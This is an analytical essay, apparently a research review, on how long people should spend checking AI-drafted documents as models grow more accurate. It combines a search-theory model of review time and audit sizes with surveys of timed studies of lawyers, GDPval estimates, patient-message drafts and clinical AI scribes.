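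A change in the mix of errors can raise the average time needed to find one, even if no individual error becomes harder to find. Suppose it takes two minutes to find an invented case and 20 minutes to find a misdescribed one. In a batch of memoranda, an old model produces eight invented cases and two misdescribed ones, an average of 5.6 minutes per error. A new model produces one invented case and two misdescribed ones, which raises the average to 14 minutes. A lawyer who only checks whether each case exists would catch 80% of the old model's errors and 33% of the new one's, missing two errors with either model.

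No published study seems to have measured how long reviewers take to find errors in drafts from successive generations of AI. Researchers could give similar reviewers drafts by old and new models on the same questions and record when they found each error. They would also have to account for the errors that nobody found. If a reviewer finds one error in three minutes and gives up on another after forty, averaging only the successful searches gives three minutes. As the remaining errors became subtler, more of them would drop out of that average, and search time could appear to fall while it was rising.

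## Does a more accurate system need more checking or less?

As a system becomes more accurate, a reviewer may spend less time on each document but more time per error found. A firm that wants to stop checking altogether must first audit enough drafts to show that it can, and a more accurate system doesn't reduce the number of drafts required. Nobody has measured how long reviewers search for errors across successive generations of AI, so most of the answer has to come from a theoretical model.

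### How long should a reviewer check?

*Counting the Bandages* sets out a simple one. A reviewer decides in advance to check a draft for V minutes. If the draft contains an error, the probability of finding it is

d = 1 − exp(−V/κ),

where κ is the mean search time. The formula comes from naval search theory of the 1940s and describes someone who searches steadily without knowing where to look. If κ is five minutes, the reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen.

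The model also assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters, that repairs are sound and that there are no false alarms. In the model, the reviewer knows the error rate p, the repair time R and the downstream loss L, which is larger than R, and wants to minimise the total time lost, whoever loses it. Real cases break some of these assumptions. In *Brooks*, Claude's repairs introduced new errors, and in *Flycatcher*, much of the lost time was MacMull's rather than Feldman's.

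The expected total for each draft is the checking time, plus R if there is an error and the reviewer finds it, or L if there is an error and it escapes:

V + p[dR + (1 − d)L].

Putting in the formula for d gives

V + pL − p(L − R)(1 − exp(−V/κ)).

Another minute of checking is worth it if it saves more than a minute later. After V minutes, the next one saves about p(L − R)exp(−V/κ)/κ minutes. This falls as V grows, because the longer the reviewer has searched, the less likely it is that an error remains unfound. Setting it equal to one and solving for V gives the best checking time:

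V* = κ ln(p/p†), where p† = κ/(L − R).

If p is at or below p†, even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, so the reviewer shouldn't check at all.

Suppose κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 minutes and L is 600 minutes. Then p† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of drafts contain an error, checking initially saves 11.8 minutes per minute spent, and the reviewer should check for 12.3 minutes.

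### What changes when errors become rarer

With the same κ, R and L, the model gives these results for better systems:

| Drafts with an error (p) | Checking per draft | Errors caught (d) | Drafts released with an error | Checking per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 min | 92% | 0.85% | 135 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 58% | 0.85% | 373 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 15% | 0.85% | 543 min |
| 0.5% | none | none | 0.5% | none found |

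When p falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer spends about a fifteenth as long on each draft but four times as long per error found. Over 1,000 drafts, the reviewer spends about 206 hours finding 92 errors with the old system, and 14 hours finding one or two with the new one. A reviewer who remembers only how rarely checking finds an error will feel that the work has become less rewarding, although there is far less of it. A reviewer who follows the formula never spends more than L − R, here 590 minutes, per error found.

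The share of drafts released with an error is p × exp(−V*/κ), which equals p† as long as p is above p†. In that range, a more accurate system does not lower the share, because the reviewer spends less time checking and this fully offsets the improvement.

The falling detection rate resembles the prevalence effect, even though this reviewer is neither bored nor complacent. When errors become ten times rarer, the share missed rises tenfold, from 8.5% to 85%, so the fall in detection exactly cancels out the benefit of better drafts. A hospital that found its doctors catching a smaller share of errors after an upgrade would therefore need to know p, κ and L before blaming the doctors.

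Making errors easier to find can improve both speed and quality. If κ falls from 5 minutes to 2.5, p† halves to 0.42%. The best checking time then drops from 12.3 minutes to 7.9 when p is 10%, but rises from 0.8 minutes to 2.1 when p is 1%. It rises in the second case because checking was barely worthwhile before and now finds more errors per minute.

### When a better system needs longer checking

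A better system can need more minutes of checking per document if its remaining errors are harder to find and would do a lot of damage. Suppose L is 6,000 minutes (100 hours), p is 10% and κ is 5. The reviewer should then check for 24 minutes. If a new system halves p to 5% and its errors are as easy to find as before, 20 minutes is enough. But if its errors are harder to find, so that κ doubles to 10, the reviewer should check for 34 minutes. Even with the longer check, the share of drafts released with an error doubles, from 0.08% to 0.17%.

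At lower stakes, the same change shortens checking. With L at 600 minutes, V* falls from 12.3 minutes to 10.8. In this example, the effect reverses at an L of 810 minutes, or 13.5 hours.

When errors are harder to find, the reviewer needs longer to reach any given detection rate, but each minute also achieves less, which is a reason to stop sooner. In the model, a small rise in κ lengthens the best checking time only if p is more than about 2.7 times p†. With p at 2% and L at 600, doubling κ cuts the best checking time from 4.3 minutes to 1.7 and doubles the share of drafts released with an error to 1.7%.

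This assumes the reviewer notices that errors have become harder to find. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes experiments in which researchers secretly inserted targets into displays while people searched them. When targets appeared early enough to be found quickly, people also gave up sooner on displays without a target. In one condition, they gave up more than three seconds, or 25%, sooner than people in an experiment without the manipulation. Reviewers who are used to finding invented cases within minutes may likewise stop too early when the remaining errors are misdescribed cases.

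In the high-stakes example, a reviewer who knew that p had halved but still believed that κ was 5 would check for 20 minutes, only three and a half minutes less than before. About 0.65% of drafts would then go out with an error, nearly eight times as many as with the old system, even though the new system makes half as many errors.

### Checking to a fixed standard

Many professionals aren't free to choose the checking time that minimises total minutes. Failla's rule that lawyers must read the cases they rely on applies however reliable the drafting system is. If a reviewer has to catch a fixed share of errors, d, the time needed is

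V = κ ln(1/(1 − d)).

The error rate doesn't appear in this formula, so when κ is 5, catching 90% of errors takes 11.5 minutes whether p is 10% or 1%. A more accurate system takes just as long to check, but the share of drafts released with an error falls from 1% to 0.1%. If the remaining errors are twice as hard to find, the reviewer needs 23 minutes.

The drawback is that the time spent per error found rises from about 128 minutes to 1,279, so it takes over 21 hours to prevent an error that would waste ten hours. The standard could still make sense if L were much larger, as it was for Affable Avenue, which lost its case.

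A reviewer who works through a checklist isn't searching at random either. Suppose each of the lawyer's eighty small checks takes a minute and would reveal any error it covers. The detection rate then rises in a straight line to 100% after 80 minutes. Each check is equally worthwhile, so the lawyer should do all of them or none. Doing them all is worthwhile if the error rate is above 80/(L − R), which is 13.6% for an L of 600 minutes and 1.3% for an L of 6,000. As the system improves, the best checking time stays at 80 minutes until the error rate falls below that threshold, then drops to zero.

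Factories have long used the same reasoning. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* describes a rule from W. Edwards Deming, a quality-control expert, for cases where a defective part always makes the finished product fail its test. Under this all-or-none rule, inspecting every incoming part costs least if the share of bad parts is higher than the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product. If the share is lower, inspecting none costs least.

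### More documents, and longer ones

Total checking time can rise even when each document needs less checking. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) measures the total load on reviewers as the number of documents multiplied by the minutes each one needs. In the first example above, lowering p from 10% to 2% cuts checking from 12.3 minutes per document to 4.3, so the total rises if the number of documents grows more than 2.9-fold.

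Growth on that scale is unusual but possible. Naito cites estimates that researchers who adopted language models posted between 23.7% and 89.3% more preprints, which would use up only part of the saving. But Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Lasting growth of that size would use up nearly all of the saving. The number of documents released with an error would also grow in proportion to the total, since their share stays at p†.

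Naito also argues that accuracy saves time in only part of a review. A reviewer has to work out what kind of statement a passage is (such as a fact, an inference or an opinion), judge it by the right standard and act on it. Accuracy may reduce the time spent judging, but a patent examiner still has to respond to every application. This seems right, though Naito has no measurements of how long each part takes.

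Longer documents need more checking even if each claim becomes more reliable. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, consider a reviewer who checks a random sample of claims and passes the document if all of them are true. Before the check, the document has a 50% chance of being entirely correct, and if it isn't, it contains two false claims, whatever its length. For a document that passes to have at least an 80% chance of being entirely correct, the reviewer has to check five claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80.

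False claims make up 20% of the shorter faulty document and 2.5% of the longer one. Because its error rate is one-eighth as high, the longer document needs eight times as many checks. If the reviewer still checked only five of its 80 claims and found no errors, the chance that the document was correct would rise from 50% to just 53%.

The comparison assumes that the number of false claims stays at two as the document grows. If false claims were always 20% of the total, an 80-claim document that passed five checks would still have about a 76% chance of being correct. Bańka and Chudziak tested their formula on collections of claims already labelled true or false, with no human reviewers, and assumed that checking a claim always reveals whether it is true. Even so, their result is a reason to ask a model for a short memorandum.

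### The cost of trusting a system too much

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer knows the true error rate. Now suppose that p is 10% but the reviewer believes it is 1%. With κ at 5, R at 10 and L at 600, the reviewer checks for 0.8 minutes instead of 12.3 and finds fewer errors to repair, which saves about 12 minutes per draft. But 8.5% of drafts now go out with an error, compared with 0.85%, and this adds nearly 46 minutes per draft later. The net loss is 33.5 minutes per draft, though an employer who timed only the review would see an improvement.

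In general, a reviewer who believes that the error rate is m times lower than it really is loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per draft, as long as p is above both p† and m × p†. The same formula covers excessive distrust, with m below one. A reviewer who believes that errors are ten times as common as they are loses only 7 minutes per draft. Too much checking wastes only the time spent checking, so when the error rate is uncertain, it's safer to guess high.

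Trusting a system too much does less harm when checking its drafts is barely worthwhile. If p is 2% but the reviewer believes it is 0.2%, the reviewer stops checking and loses only 2.5 minutes per draft.

Reviewers could come to trust a system too much by estimating its error rate from the errors they find. Suppose that p is 2% and the reviewer starts with the right estimate, checks for 4.3 minutes and catches 58% of errors. The error rate then appears to be 1.2%. A reviewer who accepts that figure will check for 1.5 minutes and catch 26% of errors, so the rate will appear to be 0.5%, which is below p†, and the reviewer will stop checking. After that, the reviewer can correct the estimate only if someone else discovers an error that got through. In this model, reviewers end up not checking whenever p is less than four times p†, or 3.4% with these numbers. When p is 10%, the estimate settles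 at about 9%, which does little harm.

These calculations also assume that the AI writes the draft in any case. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) let workers choose between doing a task themselves, handing it to an AI and checking the result, or handing it over unchecked. A small change in the AI or the worker can make the worker switch abruptly between these options, and a more capable AI can make the finished work worse.

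In the paper's example settings, a worker gains 8 points if a task succeeds, loses 6 if it fails, and succeeds 75% of the time when working alone. Suppose that working alone takes 1 point of effort and that the worker is no good at spotting the AI's errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker averages 3.5 points by doing the task and 3.1 by delegating it, so they do it themselves. If a better AI succeeds 70% of the time, they average 3.8 by delegating, so they hand the task over. The five-percentage-point improvement in the AI therefore lowers the success rate of the finished work from 75% to 70%.

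No one in this example is biased or misinformed. Huang and colleagues find that overestimating the AI makes such losses more common, while workers who are good at checking tend to benefit from using it.

### How many clean drafts justify not checking?

Under the model, checking is not worthwhile when p is below p†, but a reviewer can't observe p directly. A firm could estimate it by auditing drafts thoroughly. If the true error rate were p†, the chance of finding no errors in k drafts would be (1 − p†)^k. For 95% confidence that the rate is lower than p†, this chance must be 5% or less, which requires about 3/p† clean drafts in a row. With p† at 0.85%, that is 352 drafts. If L is 6,000 minutes, the firm would need nearly 3,600.

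A more accurate system still needs 352 clean drafts in a row to pass, but it is more likely to produce them. If the true error rate is 0.5%, not checking is already the right choice, yet the system has only a 17% chance of passing. At 0.1%, the chance is 70%. A firm that decided beforehand to tolerate one error would need about 560 drafts.

The number of drafts the firm must audit also depends on how many errors the auditors catch. If they caught only 60%, the firm would need about 590 clean drafts instead of 352. Catching 99% would take 23 minutes per draft when κ is 5, or 135 hours for all 352. If the errors were harder to find, κ would be higher and each audit would take longer, but p† would also rise, so the firm would need fewer audits and the total time would stay the same. The result applies only to the kind of work the firm audited, and a new version of the model could make it obsolete.

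A firm might instead skip only the passages that the system marks as reliable. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested this on six kinds of financial paperwork with four models. When the models cited their sources and stated their confidence, a reviewer had to check 49% of the output to keep the remaining errors to 1%, and errors stayed within that limit in 17 of 20 tests on new cases. Without those signals, Ahuja put the figure at 100%, even though the plain output was slightly more accurate (96.2%, against 94.8%). The 100% is too high as an average, because perfectly checking a random 74% of the plain output would have reduced the errors to 1%. But the study suggests that a less accurate system can need less checking if it shows where it is unsure.

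To rely on those signals, the firm has to know that they are accurate, which is harder to establish when errors are rarer. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves that when a model gets a share ε of its answers wrong, any method needs at least roughly 1/ε answers of known correctness to detect a mismatch of about that size between the model's confidence and its accuracy. At an error rate of 1%, that means about 100 answers, of which one would be wrong on average. If the answers are chosen at random, the number needed to measure the size of the mismatch grows with 1/ε², so it quadruples when the error rate halves. Wang tested the theory on standard question sets, not on professional documents.

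### A test on AI reviewers

*Counting the Bandages* tested parts of this search model in an experiment where a Claude model checked financial briefs. Each brief gave three figures for each of three companies, and the reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking every figure took nine lookups. With each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, a full check took 27 minutes and was worth doing if the error rate was above 4.5%.

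In 96% of the reviews where the reviewer knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated error rate of 2%, three quarters of reviews included no lookups. At 5%, just over half covered every line, and from 10% upwards they all did. The formula for V* gives about six lookups at 10%. Deming's rule therefore describes the reviewer's behaviour better than the search model does. Partial checking still had some value, since a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors.

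The researcher then gave the reviewer 40 drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer caught every error when it was told the true rate. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft by trusting the false rate, but this lost 135 minutes later.

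A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then did not look anything up, and 17.5% of the briefs went out wrong. Whenever the reviewer did look up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the draft. It therefore missed errors because it had not looked up the evidence, not because it had seen contrary evidence and ignored it, which is the strong form of automation bias.

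The experiment supports the prediction that too much trust makes work faster but worse. However, it tested no people, and much of the AI reviewer's work was arithmetic with the numbers in its instructions. The errors were also planted, because the AI drafter had made none in 140 briefs. The audit rule required about 67 clean briefs to justify not checking at these stakes, so 140 were enough if they counted as independent, but they may not, because they came from only 20 sets of company accounts.

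### Do people check this way?

An older experiment casts doubt on the idea that people adjust their checking time so finely. In *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search* (Drury and Chi, 1995), ten students inspected circuit boards under different defect rates and costs. They searched systematically and stopped after one or two complete scans, which was the best policy under the researchers' economic model. When they looked for a single kind of fault, their stopping time depended only on which fault it was, not on how common it was or what a miss would cost. If document reviewers behave like this, a more accurate system won't save much checking time unless someone changes the checking procedure.

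The time people spend checking may also be a poor guide to how many errors they catch. *No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which about 100 people rotated cubes on a screen to look for a letter T on one of the faces. The T was present in 10% of displays for some people and 50% for others. Both groups searched for about the same time and turned over about the same number of faces before deciding that there was no T, but the 10% group missed a larger share of the Ts.

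The search model can't produce this result if κ stays the same, because equal time should then mean equal detection. Perhaps people who expected to find nothing looked at the right face without taking it in. If so, rarity itself raised κ. Looking for a letter on a cube is much simpler than reading a judgment, but a lawyer might similarly open all twenty cited cases, spend as long on them as before, and still catch fewer errors, and the problem wouldn't show up on time sheets.

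The simple logarithmic formula for checking time depends on the model's detection curve, but with other curves, a reviewer who trusts the system too much still never checks longer or lets fewer errors through. The model also assumes one error per draft, so a reviewer who finds it has nothing left to find. This assumption is a bigger problem for legal work, where false citations often come in groups and a lawyer who finds one has good reason to keep looking.

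## How much of the time saved goes into checking?

When researchers timed doctors working with AI drafts, reading and editing often used up most of the time the drafts saved. The claim that lawyers should expect the same is based mainly on an argument about their duties.

### The verification-value paradox

Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that any efficiency lawyers gain from AI will bring a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand, so AI's net value to them will often be negligible. LLRX's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes the five-step argument at length.

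1. Language models reproduce patterns in text and have no built-in link to the facts, so anything they write may be false.
2. Nobody can see how a model reached its answer, so a lawyer can't judge the answer by its reasoning.
3. Lawyers must be honest and must not mislead the court, so they have to verify whatever they use.
4. The net value of AI is what it saves minus what verification costs.
5. The more important the output, the more it needs verifying, so in much legal work the cost will cancel the saving.

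Yuvaraj, in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*, calls this a hypothesis and applies it to research, drafting and document review.

The first three steps give lawyers a good reason to verify everything, but the fifth doesn't follow from them. A lawyer who researches without AI also has to read the cases, so using AI doesn't add that reading. Suppose a memorandum takes ten hours by hand: three to find the cases, four to read them and three to write. If AI finds the cases and writes the memorandum, and the lawyer still reads every case, the work takes a little over four hours. Checking could take longer than that, because the lawyer also has to rule out invented cases and look for missing ones. But it would have to take nearly ten hours for the saving to be negligible.

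Yuvaraj expects verification to keep pace because mistakes harm clients more as lawyers trust AI more. That makes verification more important, but it doesn't necessarily make it take much longer. In the search model described earlier, a tenfold rise in the stakes adds only 2.3 times the mean search time.

LLRX gives a hypothetical example in which AI does ten hours' worth of research and produces 25 citations, which might then take eight hours or more to check. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation, which is plausible for someone who reads the cases, and it would still save up to two hours.

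Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a practitioner's reply, objects that Yuvaraj has no new data and no time-and-motion study, though the reply contains no timings either. It points out that lawyers already check junior colleagues' memoranda, and argues that editing a decent first draft is faster than starting from a blank page. It also criticizes the 28-page paper for having only one paragraph on transactional and in-house lawyers who never deal with a court. A reader answered that Yuvaraj's paper is mainly about research, where lawyers can waste a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist and also have to find what the AI left out.

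The two sides mostly have different tasks in mind. Yuvaraj's argument best fits research and court filings, because the lawyer has to look outside the draft to learn whether it is true. Slaw's fits documents whose correct content the lawyer already knows, such as a contract that sets out agreed terms. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) divides the work by stakes instead, with light verification for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. But some high-stakes checks are quick. A wrong interest rate in a loan agreement could cost a client millions, yet a lawyer can compare the rate with the agreed terms in seconds. The paradox is most plausible for claims that are both important and slow to check.

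Lawyers could also save time by verifying less when a tool is reliable. According to *From Process to Evidence* (2026), an American Bar Association opinion allows this if earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the tool. A lawyer who can't test the tool has to check everything or take a significant risk, and past experience may not help because models change even when their names stay the same. So AI might save a lawyer little time because nobody has measured its error rate on that lawyer's work.

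### An estimate across 44 occupations

Lawyers are among the 44 occupations in GDPval, a collection of realistic work tasks that OpenAI uses to test AI models. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) estimated how long 220 of these tasks would take if an expert reviewed every AI deliverable. Experts reported that the tasks took an average of 404 minutes by hand. Graders took an average of 109 minutes to judge the deliverables for a task, and the researchers used this as the review time.

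In the simplest version, the expert asks for one draft, reviews it and redoes the whole task if the draft isn't good enough. The expected time is

G + C + (1 − w)H,

where G is the time the model takes, C is the review time, H is the time by hand, and w is the share of tasks on which graders preferred the model's deliverable to a human expert's. In another version, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough.

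| Model | Preferred to the expert's work | Speed with one draft | Speed with repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes per task, so it would save about 400 minutes if nobody had to review or redo anything. With one draft, reviewing takes 109 of those minutes (27%) and redoing failed tasks takes 246 (62%), leaving a saving of 44 (11%).

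The rework figure is probably too high, because the formula assumes the expert starts again whenever the draft is no better than a human expert's. When other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If experts redid only that share of the losing drafts and used the others as they were, they would work about 2.2 times as fast as by hand. *Counting the Bandages* puts the upper limit for GPT-5 at 3.56 times, which assumes that failed drafts take no time to fix.

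All these figures come from a formula, not from timing experts as they used AI. Nobody audited finished work for errors, and the formula assumes that reviewers always judge a draft correctly. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. The graders were ranking deliverables, which may take less time than finding every error in one.

Later models have scored much higher on GDPval. GPT-5.5 reached 84.9%, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.5*, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a matching speed estimate. The score can't go straight into the formula, because a 2026 poster on *GDPval* counts ties as well as wins in its headline result, while the formula counts only wins. If experts accepted 84.9% of drafts and nothing else changed, they would work about 2.3 times as fast as by hand, and review would take up 62% of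 the total time, compared with 30% for GPT-5. Even an instant and perfect model could make them only 3.7 times as fast unless they also reviewed faster.

### Why a clock is not enough

*Counting the Bandages* reports how long consultants in the management consulting experiment took on the strategy case that GPT-4 handled badly. They averaged 37.7 minutes without AI, 30.9 with GPT-4, and 26.2 with GPT-4 and the training materials. The group with the training materials also got the most answers wrong.

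Consultants given GPT-4 but no training materials saved 6.8 minutes but were 13.9 percentage points more likely to be wrong. Dividing 6.8 minutes by 0.139 gives a break-even point of 49 minutes. If correcting a wrong answer takes longer than that, the AI added more time than it saved. For the group with training materials, the break-even point is 47 minutes. A manager who measured only the time taken, and not whether the answers were right, would have concluded that the training was a success.

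### Patient messages

*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study that used hospital record logs to time doctors' replies to messages. The researchers randomly assigned 52 doctors in San Diego to get AI drafts immediately or three weeks later, and compared them with another 70 who had not volunteered. With drafts available, doctors spent 21.8% longer reading before they started a reply, and their replies were 17.9% longer. They spent 5.9% less time writing, but that difference could be due to chance.

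*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trade-off in 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians who started from a blank page typically spent 34 seconds reading and 88 writing. Those who kept at least a tenth of the draft spent 53 seconds reading and 74 writing. The extra 19 seconds of reading cancelled the 14 seconds saved on writing, and the median totals were nearly the same (157 seconds and 153). Clinicians who started from the draft but discarded nearly all of it took 171 seconds. The clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each group may have differed.

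Those 19 seconds are roughly enough to read a typical draft of about 50 words once, but not to look up a dose or search a patient's record. The lack of a time saving therefore doesn't mean that clinicians were verifying the drafts.

In the New York study, staff took a median of 331 seconds to respond when they used a draft and 355 when they didn't, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. But they used only about one draft in five, so spending six seconds on each of the four unused drafts would cancel the 24 seconds saved on the fifth. They may also have used drafts for messages that were quicker to answer anyway.

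None of these three studies checked the replies for errors. If their doctors were as likely to miss errors as those in Biro's experiment, they saved some of the time by leaving mistakes uncorrected in the replies they sent.

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, an early pilot, also found no change in reading, writing or total reply time, but staff reported a lighter workload and less emotional exhaustion. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* likewise found, across 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, that measured time savings were inconsistent but many clinicians felt less burdened. Editing may be less tiring than writing, even when it takes as long.

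The 2026 Dartmouth study that attracted attention for suggesting that doctors might spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own didn't time anyone doing either. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected 146,000 patient messages with the replies clinicians had written. They used 144,000 of these pairs to train models and built their test sets from the rest. A program then compared new AI drafts with the clinicians' replies and counted the sentences a clinician would have to add or delete to make each draft match the reply.

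By this measure, the drafts needed almost complete rewriting. On one set of 300 messages, drafts from three small models without special training covered an average of 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. But the measure counts every departure from one clinician's reply as an edit, even when the draft would have been acceptable. A real doctor might send an acceptable draft, or even a bad one, unchanged, so the measure can't show how long doctors would spend editing.

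The Dartmouth team left measuring actual editing time to future work. Tim Burdick, a doctor on the team, said that colleagues estimated they saved about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that drafts would help substantially only once doctors had to edit less than 30% of the content.

### Clinical notes

AI scribes seem to save more time than drafted messages, but the size of the saving depends on what researchers count. Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine doctors in Toronto while members of the research team played the patients. With an AI scribe, documentation time fell by 69%, from 329 seconds to 100. This counted typing, handwriting and pasting, but not reading the AI's note. The time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 seconds to 209, and the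 whole encounter was only about a minute shorter, though both differences could be due to chance.

Tan, Rafi and colleagues (2026) did include reviewing and editing time when they observed 169 consultations in Singapore for *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*. Documentation time fell 15%, from 5.3 minutes to 4.5. Total time per patient did not change significantly, but doctors spent more of the consultation looking at the patient. The nine doctors were experienced users of the scribe, so beginners might save less. Neither this study nor the Toronto one counted errors in the finished notes.

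Short, routine notes may offer a larger saving. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a study of 68 orthopaedic visits, found that documentation took a physician 81 seconds by hand, while editing the AI's version took 55 seconds. Editing therefore used about two thirds of the time saved by not writing. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found no significant difference in active editing time among 164 emergency clinicians who used both methods. They spent a median of 19.2 minutes editing notes with AI and 18.4 minutes without it. They finished the AI-assisted notes hours earlier because they started on them sooner.

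The largest comparison suggests a modest saving. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* describes a study by Rotenstein and colleagues of 8,581 clinicians at five American institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted AI scribes. For every eight scheduled hours, adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation and 13.4 fewer minutes in the record system overall. The logs used to measure this time show how long clinicians worked on their notes, but not whether they read them carefully.

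Many clinicians change little of what the AI writes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports that physicians typically changed 9% of the AI's words and left about 15% of notes untouched. In *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, a European study, more than 40% of notes had no recorded edits, and clinicians who did edit took a median of 93 seconds. A doctor may have left a note untouched after reading it closely and finding it correct, or without reading it at all.

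In *For the record*, O´Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 studies and found that few had measured how much work editing took. In one simulation, editing took an average of four and a half minutes per note. They also cite a rare before-and-after measurement of errors, in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Checking was clearly worthwhile there, but the result may not apply to AI scribes, which interpret a conversation as well as transcribing it.

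*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) makes an argument much like Yuvaraj's. Three physicians rated AI-drafted reports on 24 cases as about equal to their own but noticed no significant time saving. The paper calls this an "accountability paradox" because physicians are responsible for the whole report and so have to verify all of it, even when it is accurate. The evidence is only three physicians' ratings, but the explanation fits the earlier calculation that checking to a fixed standard takes just as long when errors are rarer.

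### What workers say about checking

Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft surveyed more than 300 knowledge workers and collected 936 examples of how they used AI at work. They found that workers' effort had moved from gathering information to verifying it, and from producing material to fitting AI output into their work. One lawyer, quoted in ScienceBlog's *AI Tools Make Workers Less Critical, More Confident, Microsoft Study Finds*, said that AI tends to make things up to support whatever the user is arguing, "so it takes valuable time to manually verify".

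Surveyed workers who had more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Trust in AI may lead people to check less, but people may also trust AI most on easy tasks, which need little critical thinking anyway. The survey therefore can't show that confidence in AI caused the difference.

All of this is self-reported. The researchers didn't time the workers or test whether their finished work was correct. In the studies of patient messages, clinicians felt less burdened even when the logs showed they had saved no time, so workers' impressions are a poor measure of time saved.

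### Has checking time fallen since 2023?

We can't answer this from the timed studies, because they differ in documents, staff and software as well as in the AI model. The three main studies of patient messages took place in 2023 and 2024, and the Dutch hospital's drafts came from GPT-4, so these studies are weak evidence of how long a doctor would spend on a draft by a 2026 model.

GDPval covers several models but assigns the same review time to all of them. The whole improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 comes from graders preferring more of the drafts, since GPT-5 took longer to produce each one. In the European scribe study, clinicians took a median of 84 seconds to edit a note both in their first two months and later. That suggests practice alone doesn't make editing faster, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a better model.

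It is unknown whether people spent more or less time checking each document as models improved from 2023 to 2026. Checking has probably become a larger share of the remaining work, because models now write in minutes what used to take hours. Total checking time may also be rising, at least in the courts, where Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of verification is growing because there are more filings and each contains more citations.

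## Why would a sensible employee stop checking?

An employee who checks an AI's drafts less as the drafts improve may be acting sensibly. In the search model, the best checking time falls as errors become rarer. The amount of checking that is best for the employee may still be too little for the client.

### Too little compared with what?

Complacency means checking too seldom, so nobody can diagnose it without knowing how often the person should have checked. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki made this argument in 2000 about experiments on monitoring automation. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their objection that calling operators complacent blames them for what "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

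*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates such a benchmark for flight simulations in which one of several tasks is automated. Applied to earlier experimental data, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention less efficiently. But their efficiency improved over time, which doesn't fit the usual explanation that growing complacency made them perform badly. Unlike in the search model, the best strategy did not depend on the automation's reliability. Anyone who calls a reviewer complacent therefore has to say which losses they are counting.

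We can apply this test to Biro's doctors, who sent about 15% of their replies with a serious error. In the search model, a reviewer who checks for the best length of time releases errors at the rate κ/(L − R). For that rate to equal 15%, L − R has to be about seven times κ. If an error took two minutes to find, the doctors checked enough only if releasing one wasted at most about 14 minutes more than fixing it. Leaving a child's ketoacidosis untreated does far more harm than that. However, the patients were fictitious and the doctors lost nothing by missing an error, so they may have checked about the right amount for someone who wanted to finish an experiment, though far too little for a real patient.

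Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety specialist whose work Aerossurance describes, would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether the person failed to see the risk or saw it and accepted it. Huang and colleagues separate these possibilities in their model of delegation. The worker in the earlier example knew that the AI was less likely to succeed and still delegated the task to save effort. A worker who believes the AI succeeds 70% of the time, when the true rate is 65%, will also delegate, but will average 3.1 points instead of the 3.5 from working alone. Better information about the AI would change this second worker's decision, but not the decision of someone who already knows the AI is worse and prefers to save the effort.

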